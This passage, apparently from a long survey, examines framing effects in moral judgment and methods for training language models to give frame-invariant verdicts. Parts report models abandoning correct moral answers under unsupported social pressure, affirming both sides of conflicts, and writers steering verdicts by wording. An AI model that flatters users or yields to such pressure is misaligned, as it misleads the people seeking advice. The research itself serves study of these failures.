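# Training models to ignore framing in moral judgment or to preserve its effects

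## What framing effects are and what a model can be trained to do about them

A framing effect occurs when someone judges the same case differently because it is described differently. Psychologists have studied such effects in people since the early 1980s. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from human writing and human ratings, and their answers to moral questions also shift with the wording. Broadly, a developer can respond by training a model either to give the same verdict however a case is described or to reproduce the way human verdicts change with the description.

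### The disease problem and the trolley

The best-known example is the disease problem. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease outbreak expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 students read the same story with the same outcomes described as deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die for certain, and under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

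Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life saved or lost counts for less than the one before. The word "saved" sets the reference point at 600 dead. Saving 200 people then feels worth more than a third of saving 600, so people prefer the certain gain to the gamble. When the options are described by how many people will "die", the reference point is nobody dead. Losing 400 then feels more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600, so people prefer the gamble.

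They use "decision frame" to mean the decision-maker's conception of the acts, outcomes and contingencies, which depends partly on the wording of the problem and partly on the person's norms and habits. Someone who trains a language model controls only the text, so in that setting a framing, or frame, is a way of presenting a case through its wording, order, viewpoint or emphasis.

The trolley problem is a case closer to ordinary moral judgment. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can throw a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) gave half of their participants dilemmas of this kind in a "Save" wording and the other half a "Kill" wording with the same outcomes. People agreed more readily with throwing the switch when the text described this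 as saving the five than when it described it as killing the one.

Neither experiment explicitly asked for a moral verdict. Participants said which programme they favoured or what they would do, so Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, left both experiments out of a review of framing effects on moral belief. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, hold instead that choosing what to do when other people's lives are at stake already involves a moral judgment. Whoever is right, a training set has to keep both the case and the question the same across framings. "What would you do?" and "Is it permissible to throw the switch?" may draw different answers, and a model trained on both could not distinguish a framing effect from the effect of changing the question.

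### Four kinds of change to a text

The mildest change is surface rewording, which alters words or sentence structure without changing how any outcome is described. For example, "the brakes have failed" becomes "the brakes no longer work". In an extreme example from Demaree-Cotton, anyone who thinks it wrong to turn the trolley is committed to thinking it wrong when they hear the story in a Scottish accent.

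Equivalent framings go further by redescribing the outcomes themselves in ways that logically imply each other, as with the 200 survivors and the 400 deaths. Besides the familiar swap of gains for losses, Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, includes changes of scale, such as counting the families who lose their homes per day or per year. The two trolley wordings are equivalent only when read with their shared introduction, which specifies who stands on which track. Without it, "Five people will be saved" does not imply "one person will die". However, Brugman notes that listeners can learn something from a speaker's choice between logically equivalent descriptions, such as which policy the speaker supports.

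An emphasis framing keeps the stated facts and makes different aspects or values of the case prominent. In Brugman's example, a politician can present homelessness as a violation of children's right to safe housing or as a cost to the emergency services. Researchers in political communication often let the two versions mention different consequences. Training data need a stricter rule that both versions include all the facts, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the emphasis or the missing information changed the verdict. One version of a trolley case might open with the five people who will die unless somebody acts, and mention the man on the side track in its last line. Another might open with that man, who is in no danger until somebody throws the switch, and mention the five afterwards. Most research on political messages uses emphasis framings, which made up about nine in ten of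 the frames tested in a review that Brugman reports.

Putting fifteen workers on the track instead of five changes the facts and so creates a new case. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, used this example to illustrate what they excluded from their meta-analysis as "not truly a framing effect". The distinction matters for training because a model may be right to change its verdict when the facts change.

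It can be hard to tell whether two versions of a case differ only in framing. Several experiments change the person at the switch from "John" to "you", and many authors treat this difference as irrelevant. Demaree-Cotton doubts that it is, because readers know a good deal about their own motives, feelings and abilities but nothing about John's, so the change may bring in morally relevant information that the text never states. Order effects are also hard to classify, because the wording of a case can stay the same while the case before it changes. Philosophers usually count this as framing, but psychologists and behavioural economists often reserve the term for changes in wording.

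Anyone who labels two texts in a dataset as framings of one case has already made the moral judgment that they don't differ in any relevant way. Many definitions of "framing effect" include this judgment. Demaree-Cotton, for example, uses the term only for the influence of morally irrelevant differences. A more neutral definition counts any change of verdict that follows a change of framing, whether or not the change is a mistake. We need the neutral definition to ask which framing effects carry moral information, because under the narrower one the question would be a contradiction.

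### From human judgments to training targets

In supervised training, a developer shows a model many inputs, each paired with a target, and adjusts the model until its outputs come close to the targets. For moral judgment, the input is a text describing a case and the target comes from people who have judged it. If forty people read the trolley case and thirty call it permissible to throw the switch, the developer can use a hard label, which records only the majority verdict ("permissible"), or a soft label, which records the share of people who gave each verdict (0.75 permissible, 0.25 wrong).

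The dataset in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is a large example of the second kind of record. It contains 1,618 real dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly, and 51,776 judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma. Russo and colleagues kept the share of commenters who found the behaviour acceptable, whereas earlier work on the same forum had mostly kept one label per dilemma, from the majority or from the most popular comment. They used these shares to test models, not to train them, but the shares could also serve as soft labels.

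Let x be a case, f a framing of it, and y a verdict. p(y | x, f) is the share of people who give verdict y when they read case x in framing f, and q(y | x, f) is the probability that the model assigns to that verdict on the same text. We can then state each possible training target exactly, as a different condition on q.

- **One verdict for all framings.** The developer picks a single verdict y* for the case, and the target is q(y* | x, f) = 1 for every f.
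- **One pooled soft label for all framings.** The developer averages the human distributions over the framings, p̄(y | x) = Σ w(f) p(y | x, f), with weights w(f) that sum to one. The target is q(y | x, f) = p̄(y | x) for every f.
- **A separate soft label for each framing**, or frame-conditional target. Here the target is q(y | x, f) = p(y | x, f), so the model should match the people who read that particular text.

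The disease problem shows how much these can differ. The table gives the probability that a perfectly trained model would assign to the certain option if the two groups of students are weighted equally.

| Target | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict, by overall majority | 0 | 0 |
| Pooled soft label | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Separate soft labels | 0.72 | 0.22 |

Across both groups, 53% preferred the gamble, so a majority vote makes the gamble the single verdict, even under the wording where 72% of people rejected it. If the dataset has three "saved" texts for every "die" text, the pooled share for the certain option rises to about 60% and the verdict reverses. A majority vote therefore gives the same answer across framings, but that answer still depends on which framings the developer happened to collect. The developer can avoid this by basing y* on something other than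 a vote, such as a written principle, but then has to defend that choice.

Labeling each text separately with its majority answer meets none of the three definitions. The "saved" text would be labeled "certain option" and the "die" text "gamble". A model that fitted both labels perfectly would give the certain option a probability of 1 in the first text and 0 in the second, while the share of people who chose it fell only from 0.72 to 0.22.

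### Disagreement and dependence on framing

Using soft labels and choosing to keep framing effects are separate decisions, though both involve variation in human verdicts. People can disagree even when the framing makes no difference. Suppose half the readers call it permissible to turn the trolley, both when the text speaks of saving and when it speaks of killing. Disagreement is then as large as it can be, but the verdicts don't depend on the framing. Framing can also determine the verdict when everyone who reads the same text agrees, as when every reader of the "saving" text says "permissible" and every reader of the "killing" text says "wrong".

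The pooled soft label is 50/50 in both situations. It preserves the disagreement in the first, but in the second it makes a shift that affected everybody look like a split of opinion.

For a yes-or-no verdict the two quantities separate exactly. Write p(f) for the share who say yes under framing f, and p̄ for the weighted average of those shares. Then

p̄(1 − p̄) = Σ w(f) p(f)(1 − p(f)) + Σ w(f) (p(f) − p̄)²

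The left side is the total spread in the pooled label. The first term on the right is the average disagreement among people who read the same text, and the second is the spread due to framing. For the disease problem the total is 0.249, of which 0.187 is disagreement and 0.0625 is framing. About a quarter of what looks like difference of opinion in the pooled label therefore comes from the wording. A model trained on the pooled label gives the same distribution whichever text it reads, but that distribution still includes the spread due to framing.

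These figures don't show what any one person would do, because Tversky and Kahneman gave each wording to a different group. If the groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently under the other wording, and the proportion could be as high as 94%. Demaree-Cotton reads the gap between two groups as the chance that the frame determined a given person's verdict, which holds only if nobody moves against the general trend. McDonald and colleagues criticise this inference for hiding differences between people. Likewise, a frame-conditional target can teach a model the share of people who give each answer under each framing, but not which people would change their answers.

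Most collections of moral judgments record how people disagree but don't measure how their judgments depend on framing. In the Reddit data, each dilemma has one teller, usually a party to the dispute, so the commenters' verdicts give p(y | x, f) for only one framing f. Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o mini retell each dilemma in more neutral language to reduce the risk that the models under test would recognise the post. They then compared the models' verdicts on the retelling with the human verdicts on the original. This comparison assumes that the retelling would not have changed the human verdicts. That may be true, but confirming it would require new human judgments on the retold dilemmas.

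### What is at stake

People already bring moral questions to language models in their own words. Two sisters who have fallen out over the care of a parent will describe the quarrel differently, each putting the facts in the order that seems natural to her. If both accounts contain the same facts, a model trained toward one verdict should give both sisters the same answer, and a model trained on a pooled soft label should give both the same division of opinion. A model trained on a frame-conditional target would give each sister a prediction of how people tend to react to the story as she told it, so the two answers might conflict.

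Russo and colleagues tested models, including GPT-4o mini and o3-mini, that newer systems have since overtaken. The models did not reliably reproduce the disagreement among human commenters, though they came close to the human distribution when commenters nearly all agreed. On the most divided dilemmas, which are presumably the ones people most want advice about, the GPT models differed from the human split by about 34 percentage points on average. Even the best performers often settled on a single answer to these dilemmas, usually "acceptable".

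The choice of target matters beyond advice, because developers also use human judgments to teach models what to value. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that professional philosophers showed framing effects on a disease-type problem as large as those of other academics, so better-qualified judges would not remove the problem. It is also uncertain whether people have a stable opinion underneath the effects. Kahneman later wrote of some cases that "our moral intuitions are about descriptions, not about substance" (quoted in the lecture notes *Framing Effects*). If that holds for moral judgment in general, human verdicts contain no frame-free answer for a model to recover, and a developer who wants one verdict per case must get it from elsewhere. The notes find too little evidence to decide whether Kahneman is right.

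## The case for giving the same verdict under every framing

Even if people have no stable opinion for framing to distort, a developer may have reasons to want a model to have one. The oldest reason comes from decision theory, which describes how people should choose, whether or not they actually choose that way.

### Preferences about outcomes

The principle of extensionality, also called invariance, holds that a preference between options should depend on their outcomes and not on how somebody describes them. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman rank it among four assumptions behind expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Many theorists have given up the weakest, cancellation, which tells people to ignore any state of the world in which their options have the same outcome. Some have given up transitivity, under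 which anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Dominance and invariance both seem essential to Tversky and Kahneman. Dominance is the rule that people should take an option that is better in one state and no worse in any other. Invariance is so basic that most theorists assume it without stating it.

People whose choices change with the framing can end up with less of what they want. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss, which 73% chose, together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better at the same odds. Only 3% chose it, although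 everybody did when the experimenters added up the options for them.

Condemning the switch in one wording of the trolley case and allowing it in another doesn't lose anyone money, but Fisher (2023), in *Description invariance*, states the principle for evaluations of any kind, which would include moral verdicts. A rational person who knew everything would evaluate a thing the same way under every description. Fisher allows the rest of us to evaluate it differently if, for all we know, the two descriptions apply to different things or circumstances, and that difference would justify different evaluations. For example, a student who doesn't know that Cicero and Tully were the same man can reasonably rate Cicero the better orator. But a shopper who has tried on a dress can't reasonably rate its fit higher when the shop assistant calls it "the Givenchy one" instead of "the yellow one".

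With these exceptions, the principle covers surface rewording. It covers equivalent framings if the text settles every fact that bears on the verdict, and emphasis framings only if both versions contain the same facts. Fisher also excuses readers who take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200", so a developer who relies on the principle should write "exactly 200". The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez would restrict the principle much further, but Fisher sees little reason to do so until experiments show that people violate the refined version.

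Tversky and Kahneman hold that a person should choose the same way under two descriptions if, on reflection, she would say they present the same problem. They also reported that people who see that their own answers conflict want to be consistent. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) point out that this report rested on anecdotes. They cite two experiments by Frisch (1993) on people who had shown a framing effect in the disease problem. Afterwards, 69% in one experiment but only 47% in the other said the two wordings should be treated the same. Fisher also doubts the reflection test, because comparing two wordings side by side may change how people read each one. Judges who see both versions of a training case may therefore be doing a different task from judges who see one.

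Invariance doesn't determine which verdict to give. Both programmes in the disease problem save 200 lives on average, so, as McKenzie and colleagues' analysis implies, someone who cares only about the average can choose either programme under either wording without error. A model that always picks the certain option and a model that always picks the gamble both satisfy the principle. A model trained on the pooled soft label also satisfies it, by giving the certain option a probability of 0.47 in both wordings. The decision-theoretic argument therefore supports a distribution that is stable across wordings, and a developer who wants a single verdict needs a further reason.

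### Conflicting verdicts and error

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong offers one, because his argument concerns whether moral judgments are correct. He is attacking the view that some moral intuitions are justified without support from any other belief. Demaree-Cotton sets out his argument, published in 2008, in steps that we can paraphrase as follows:

1. If we form moral intuitions in circumstances where they are unreliable, and we ought to know this, then those intuitions are not justified unless we can confirm them by inference from something else.
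2. Wherever framing affects our moral intuitions, those intuitions are unreliable.
3. Framing affects them in a wide range of situations.
4. We should be aware that it does.
5. So in those situations our moral intuitions need such confirmation before they are justified.

The second step assumes that wording cannot make an act right or wrong. Suppose the "save" and "kill" versions of the trolley case are morally equivalent, and someone calls turning the trolley permissible in one and wrong in the other. At least one of those verdicts is mistaken, even if nobody can tell which. This holds even if framing effects come from stable intuitions that contradict each other, as a post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog suggests, because contradictory intuitions can't all be right.

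Demaree-Cotton objects that the existence of framing effects does not by itself show that our intuitions are unreliable. We could still trust them if rewording changed only one verdict in ten thousand. She calls a belief "determined by a frame" when the person would have held a contrary belief if only the frame had been different. She then amends two of Sinnott-Armstrong's premises to say that intuitions are unreliable if framing is *sufficiently likely* to determine them (2*), and that in many circumstances it is sufficiently likely to do so (3*). Sinnott-Armstrong had given a 45% probability of error as an example of one that is too high. Demaree-Cotton estimates that framing determines about 20% of verdicts in the experiments that found an effect, and concludes that he has not established 3*.

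The chance that a frame determined a verdict differs from the chance that the verdict is wrong. Someone whose verdict flips between two equally common framings is wrong under one of them, so if framing determines 20% of verdicts, at least 10% are wrong. The true figure could be far higher, because people who give the same verdict under both framings may be wrong both times. Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, makes this point against reading Demaree-Cotton's figures as a measure of reliability.

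Her amendment doesn't settle how much error is too much. McDonald and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, reply that this depends on the stakes, and that mistaken moral judgments can break up families and friendships. Demaree-Cotton also suggests that several frames may act on one judgment. If three frames each had an independent 20% chance of determining a verdict, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. She knew of no research on how such frames combine. Their combined effect matters for chatbots because anyone who types out a quarrel chooses the words, the order and the viewpoint all at once.

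Another objection is that the argument assumes the framings are morally equivalent. McDonald and colleagues answer that framing effects still show unreliability when the frames are equivalent. That is right, but the argument then applies to a pair of texts only once someone has shown that they are morally equivalent. This is easy to show for surface rewording. Demaree-Cotton also accepts moral equivalence for equivalent descriptions and for changes in the order of cases, but not for the change from "John" to "you". Equivalence is harder to show for emphasis framings, because one version may give a fact more prominence than it deserves, and whether it does is a moral question.

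If each case has one correct verdict, there is a reason to prefer a single verdict to a soft label that pools verdicts across frames. In Demaree-Cotton's example, 90% of people call an act right under one frame and 20% do under the other. With the frames weighted equally, the pooled label is 55% "right" and 45% "wrong", so at least 45% of the verdicts are mistaken whichever answer is correct. A model that answered in those proportions would also be mistaken at least 45% of the time. But the same arithmetic applies when people split 55% to 45% after reading the same text, so it is a reason not to treat any divided set of intuitions as correct labels, whether or not framing caused the division.

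Making a model consistent would not meet Sinnott-Armstrong's demand for independent confirmation, since the model could be consistently wrong. A developer might look for that confirmation in an argument or a written principle. Expert intuitions are unlikely to provide it, because Schwitzgebel and Cushman found framing effects in philosophers.

Andow adds a reason to stabilise the strength of a moral judgment as well as the yes-or-no answer. On a scale from 1 to 6, people's agreement with a moral claim might average 1.2 under one framing and 2.5 under another. Most people reject the claim both times, but much less firmly the second time. Andow argues that such shifts matter because people weigh intuitions against each other to work out a moral position, and a weakened intuition may be outweighed. By the same reasoning, a model whose probability for "wrong" falls from 0.95 to 0.55 when the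 framing changes has a framing effect, even though it still favours "wrong".

### Steering by description

Framing effects let whoever writes the description influence the verdict. An official who wants the certain programme approved can write that 200 people will be saved, and a rival who prefers the gamble can write that 400 will die, without either of them lying. A model trained on frame-conditional targets would favour the certain option at 0.72 for the first official and the gamble at 0.78 for the second. Either official could also test a dozen drafts on the model in private and submit the one that worked best. Testing would help because an attempt to influence the model can have the opposite effect. In the Reddit dilemmas used in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), a line of self-justification slightly increased the blame that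 models put on the narrator.

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested whether models follow good and bad advice equally. They gave nine models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama, 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions with two options each. The moral questions came from ETHICS, a benchmark that labels one answer to each question as correct. Kim and Flanigan recorded each model's initial answer, then asked again with a note above the question. The note claimed, without giving a reason, that experts or most respondents favoured one of the options. Half the notes backed the benchmark's answer and half backed the other. With three strengths of note and three kinds of prompt, the experiment produced 972,000 answers.

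They then calculated two rates. The harmful compliance rate is the share of initially correct answers that a model abandoned when the note was misleading. The beneficial compliance rate is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrected when the note was helpful. The beneficial rate divided by the harmful rate is the compliance asymmetry, A. A model that accepts corrections and resists bad advice has an A well above 1, while a model that follows any advice equally has an A of about 1. The table shows the averages across the nine models for the strongest notes. The A in the table is the average of the nine models' ratios, so it differs from the ratio of the two average rates.

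| Questions | Beneficial compliance | Harmful compliance | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 40.2% | 31.8% | 1.58 |
| Moral | 36.8% | 37.1% | 1.04 |

Changing the prompt made little difference to A on moral questions. When Kim and Flanigan asked the models to reason briefly before answering, the rates at which they followed bad moral advice and accepted moral corrections both rose to about 51%. When the models were told not to conform to outside consensus, both rates fell to about 17%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models do not distinguish moral pressure toward a right answer from pressure toward a wrong one.

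The evidence for this blindness is weak, because the models' initial moral answers matched the benchmark only 50.3% of the time, no better than guessing. Both rates measure how often a model drops its answer when a note contradicts it. If chance alone decides which initial answers count as correct, the two rates should be about equal however good the model's moral judgment is. Even on questions where at least seven of the nine models initially agreed, Kim and Flanigan found that the models' answers matched the benchmark only about 51% of the time, which suggests a problem with the labels or with the conversion to two options.

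The rates at which models changed their moral answers don't depend on the labels being right. Overall, the models changed more than a third of the moral answers contradicted by a note with no argument, though the rate ranged from about one in ten for the largest Llama model to about two in three for GPT-4o mini. Newer systems have since overtaken all nine models. The notes added a claim about what other people think and left the description of the case unchanged, so the experiment shows that a writer can steer moral verdicts with social pressure, which is different from framing.

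The steering argument applies to every kind of framing that a writer controls, including emphasis and viewpoint, even where the wording normally carries information. McKenzie and colleagues observe that speakers tend to quote a treatment's survival rate when survival is relatively high, so a patient can learn something from the wording. But a writer who wants a particular verdict will pick the favourable wording whatever the facts are, so the reader learns nothing about the facts from it.

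A stable distribution over verdicts is enough to stop this kind of steering, and it may be safer than a single verdict if training leaves some dependence on framing. Suppose a rewording raises a model's probability for "permissible" from 0.49 to 0.51. This reverses the answer if the model outputs only the more probable verdict, but changes it by only two percentage points if the model outputs the distribution.

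### Equal treatment

Most people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel tell the story as well as they can, without trying to steer the answer, but some tell it better than others. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva worry about equity when outcomes depend on "presentation skill" instead of moral substance. If a model tells a fluent writer that she did nothing wrong, but tells someone who did the same thing and writes haltingly that he should apologise, it has treated like cases differently. The difference in fluency may well come from their schooling or first language.

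The equal-treatment argument is strongest for surface rewording, where differences in fluency show most. It also applies to order and emphasis, since people differ in what they think to put first. It doesn't apply when a poor narrator leaves out facts, because the full and incomplete accounts then present the model with different cases. A follow-up question would help more there than an invariance objective.

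The same verdict needs different wording when the narrator changes. If two sisters each describe their quarrel in the first person, the model should blame the same sister both times, telling one "you were wrong" and the other "your sister was wrong". A training objective that rewarded identical wording would teach it to tell both sisters they were right. Models already do something like this. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite a study by Cheng and colleagues in which models affirmed both sides in nearly half of the Reddit conflicts when given each side's perspective.

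Whether a stable distribution treats people equally depends on how the model turns it into an answer. Suppose two people bring the disease problem to a model, one in each wording, and the model draws each answer at random from its distribution. With frame-conditional targets, they get conflicting answers 62% of the time (0.72 × 0.78 + 0.28 × 0.22). With the pooled soft label, both have the same odds of each answer, but they still get conflicting answers 50% of the time (2 × 0.47 × 0.53). Giving both people the same verdict removes the conflict. Telling both how opinion divides also removes it, but then neither gets a verdict.

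## How models are trained to give the same verdict across framings

Most methods for removing framing effects are forms of consistency training, in which a developer trains a model to respond similarly to related inputs. The methods share one basic loss, the quantity that training reduces, and differ mainly in what they add to it.

### The general loss and its anchor

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, give the loss in a general form. For a case x and two framings f₁ and f₂, it amounts to

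L = E[d(g(x, f₁), g(x, f₂))]

Here g is some feature of the model's output or internal state, d measures how far apart its two values are, and E is the average over cases and pairs of framings. Anyone who uses this loss has to make four choices:

- which changes to apply to the text, such as swapping "save" for "kill" or adding the user's opinion
- what must agree, such as the verdict, the probability of each verdict, the whole reply or the network's internal activations
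- how to measure disagreement, for example by a squared difference or by a divergence between two probability distributions
- how to enforce agreement, for example by adding a penalty during training, by generating labels to train on or by rewarding replies that bring the versions closer.

The loss doesn't measure whether a verdict is right. A model that answers "permissible" to every case, including murder for fun, has a loss of zero, and so does a model that gives every verdict equal probability in every case. The developer therefore needs an anchor to determine which answer the versions should share. The anchor can be human labels, the model's majority answer, or its answer to one chosen version of the text.

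Most of the experiments that follow used questions with known answers, so a rise in accuracy can confirm that the model's answers became better as well as more consistent. Developers can't check moral verdicts this way unless they have independent grounds for calling some of them correct.

### Anchoring to human labels

Paraphrase augmentation is the simplest method. The developer rewords a labeled case in several ways, gives each version the same label and trains as usual. With y* as the label, the loss for one case is −Σ log q(y* | x, f), summed over the framings. The loss is zero only when the model gives y* a probability of 1 under every framing, which makes its verdicts consistent. At any higher loss, the model may still do better on some wordings than on others.

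Consistency regularization adds a penalty for that difference. In Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning (PPCL), a method from 2024, the loss is

L = λ₁ · CE(original) + λ₂ · CE(paraphrase) + λ₃ · JSD

CE is the cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives the labeled answer a high probability. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages how far each of two distributions lies from their midpoint. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions with no outcome in common. If a model gave the certain option in the disease problem a probability of 0.72 in the "saved" wording and 0.22 in the "die" wording, the divergence would be about 0.19 bits. The weights λ set how much consistency counts relative to fitting the labels.

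Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, compared augmentation with regularization on reward models. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot, so any sensitivity to wording in the scores can carry over. Let s be the human score for an answer, r the model's score for it and r′ the model's score for a paraphrase of it. The two losses are

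- augmentation: (r − s)² + (r′ − s)²
- regularization: (r − s)² + α(r − r′)², with α = 10.

Augmentation and regularization both penalise disagreement between r and r′. If m is the average of r and r′, the augmentation loss equals 2(m − s)² + ½(r − r′)². The second term is this penalty, and its weight is fixed and fairly low. Regularization lets the developer raise it.

Wu and colleagues then measured how often each reward model ranked the better of two answers higher, before and after 28 kinds of change to the text, such as paraphrases, typos, added quotation marks and reformatted code. The table gives both accuracies.

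| Questions | Standard training | Augmentation | Regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

Regularization gave the smallest fall in accuracy in every row, partly because it also lowered accuracy on the original texts. On the safety questions, the regularized model did worse than the standard one both before and after the changes, so its smaller fall there is not an improvement. On the changed texts in the other three sets, it was about three to four points more accurate than the standard model and two to three points more accurate than the augmented one. Wu and colleagues trained only on paraphrases, and most of the test changes were of other kinds, so the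 training also generalized.

These tests concerned the quality of answers, not moral verdicts. When someone asks a chatbot about a quarrel, the framing is in the prompt, but Wu and colleagues paraphrased only the answers in training because paraphrasing the users' prompts had worked less well in early trials.

In a broader comparison from September 2026, *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik found less benefit from added penalties. They trained two Llama and two Qwen models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 48 datasets of standard language tasks, then tested them on 11 datasets from tasks absent from training. None of the tasks involved moral verdicts. Each dataset came with several templates, or ways of posing the same question. The baseline models were trained on one template per dataset, and the others on many.

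Training on many templates helped the small models most. On the worst template, the smallest Llama model's score rose from 0.21 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures overlap with the reference answer. Small models did best with a single template in each batch, the group of examples a model processes before each update of its weights. When all the templates for an example shared a batch, their updates conflicted in direction on 57–64% of the weights. Mixing templates this way narrowed the gap in scores between the best and worst templates, but mostly by lowering the best score.

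Sadrieh and Štefánik also tested PPCL and a contrastive method called CoIN. CoIN pulls together the internal representations of prompts that mean the same and pushes apart those of prompts that look alike but mean different things, so the model can't satisfy the penalty by representing every prompt identically. Neither method reliably beat the simple one-template batches, though CoIN had the best average score on the larger Qwen model and PPCL did best on the larger Llama model by a second measure of accuracy. PPCL's penalty brought the Llama models' answers closer together on the kinds of task they had trained on, but this advantage disappeared on new tasks. Training on many templates had already cut the divergence to between a half and a fifth of its earlier level, leaving little for the penalty to reduce.

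Under every method Sadrieh and Štefánik tested, the gap between the best and worst template was still 40–57% of performance. They tuned PPCL's consistency weight only on the two small models and took CoIN's settings from earlier work, so better tuning might improve the penalties somewhat.

### Anchoring to the model's own answers

Labels are expensive to collect, and a human label for a moral case may itself depend on the wording that the judges read. Some methods therefore take the anchor from the model. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, use a majority vote:

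1. The model answers the same question in several wordings.
2. If more than half of its answers agree, that answer becomes the label for every wording. If not, the method skips the question.
3. Training raises the probability of this label under every wording.
4. A further penalty pulls the less confident and dissenting wordings toward the average distribution of the wordings that most confidently gave the majority answer.

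Hejabi and colleagues tested the method on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and 11 datasets, with 4 to 15 wordings per dataset. The tasks included deciding whether one sentence follows from another and choosing the right ending for a story, but none involved moral verdicts. Agreement, the chance that two wordings received the same answer, rose by 11.6 percentage points on average, and F1, a measure of accuracy, rose by 8.9 points. Nearly all of the gain came from the majority label, since agreement still rose by 11.7 points and F1 by 8.4 without the penalty in step 4. An older method that only trains the model to treat the wordings more alike, without a majority label, slightly lowered agreement.

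The majority can also be wrong. On a dataset for testing whether models can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, agreement rose from 85% to 87% while F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0.

Suppose the voting rule were applied to moral framing, with one "save" text and one "kill" text for each case. Whenever the wording changed the model's verdict, the vote would be tied and the method would skip the case, so it would train only on cases where this framing made no difference. An uneven mix of texts would prevent ties, but the mix would then determine the verdict, as it can in a vote among people.

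Averaging the model's scores avoids ties but can fail in another way, as Pinneri and Louizos (2025) found with guard models in *Guarding the Meaning*. Guard models rate a chatbot's answers as safe or unsafe, and one gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41. Pinneri and Louizos had a language model paraphrase each answer, computed a common target from the guard model's scores for the whole set, and trained the guard model to minimize the average absolute difference between its scores and that target.

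When the target was the mean score, the guard models drifted toward the constant answer of calling everything safe. Label flips became rare, but accuracy on a separate safety test fell by about 1%. Pinneri and Louizos therefore made the target depend on how the scores were distributed. If a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, close to the main group. If a few score much less safe, it is the 75th percentile, and if the scores are balanced, it is the 40th. Models trained this way flipped labels more often than those trained on the mean, but accuracy rose in five of the six models and barely changed in the sixth.

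The average flip rate still fell considerably, from between 28% and 51% in the untrained guard models to between 7% and 25% after training. An answer counts as flipped if even one of its paraphrases changes the label. The averages give equal weight to three groups of answers, those the model rated confidently safe, ambiguous and confidently unsafe, so they are not the share of all answers that flip. Fewer than 1% of the confidently safe answers flipped before training.

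Results were less consistent on styles not used in training, such as legalese and pirate talk. Across the six models and three confidence groups, 14 of the 18 flip rates fell and four rose.

Training also improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, cutting calibration error by up to 40%. Pinneri and Louizos see consistency and calibration as improving each other, because temperature scaling, a standard way to correct a trained model's confidence, cut flips among ShieldGemma's ambiguous answers from 50% to 3%. But temperature scaling never moves a score across the line between safe and unsafe, so it cannot change whether a given paraphrase flips the verdict. The drop must come from a change in which answers count as ambiguous. The evidence that consistency training improves calibration is better, though it comes from safety labels. Pinneri and Louizos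 did not test moral dilemmas, where measuring calibration would first require agreement on which verdicts are right.

Their data also illustrate how hard it is to automate judging whether two texts are equivalent. They tested their automatic judge on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, and only 64% of the pairs it accepted were similar enough by the human ratings. A stricter cut-off raised this to 92%, but the judge found fewer than 7% of the suitable pairs. They list "Don't let anyone in" and "Prevent any unauthorized access" as paraphrases, although the second sentence allows some people in. A moral dataset with pairs like this would train a model to ignore a difference that could matter.

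### Anchoring to a clean prompt

Chua and colleagues introduced bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) to reduce sycophancy and similar biases. The developer starts with a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question, and makes a second version with an added cue, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?" The model answers the clean prompt, and the developer then trains it to give the same reply to the version with the cue. The loss is −log q(y | prompt with cue), where y is the model's reply to the clean prompt.

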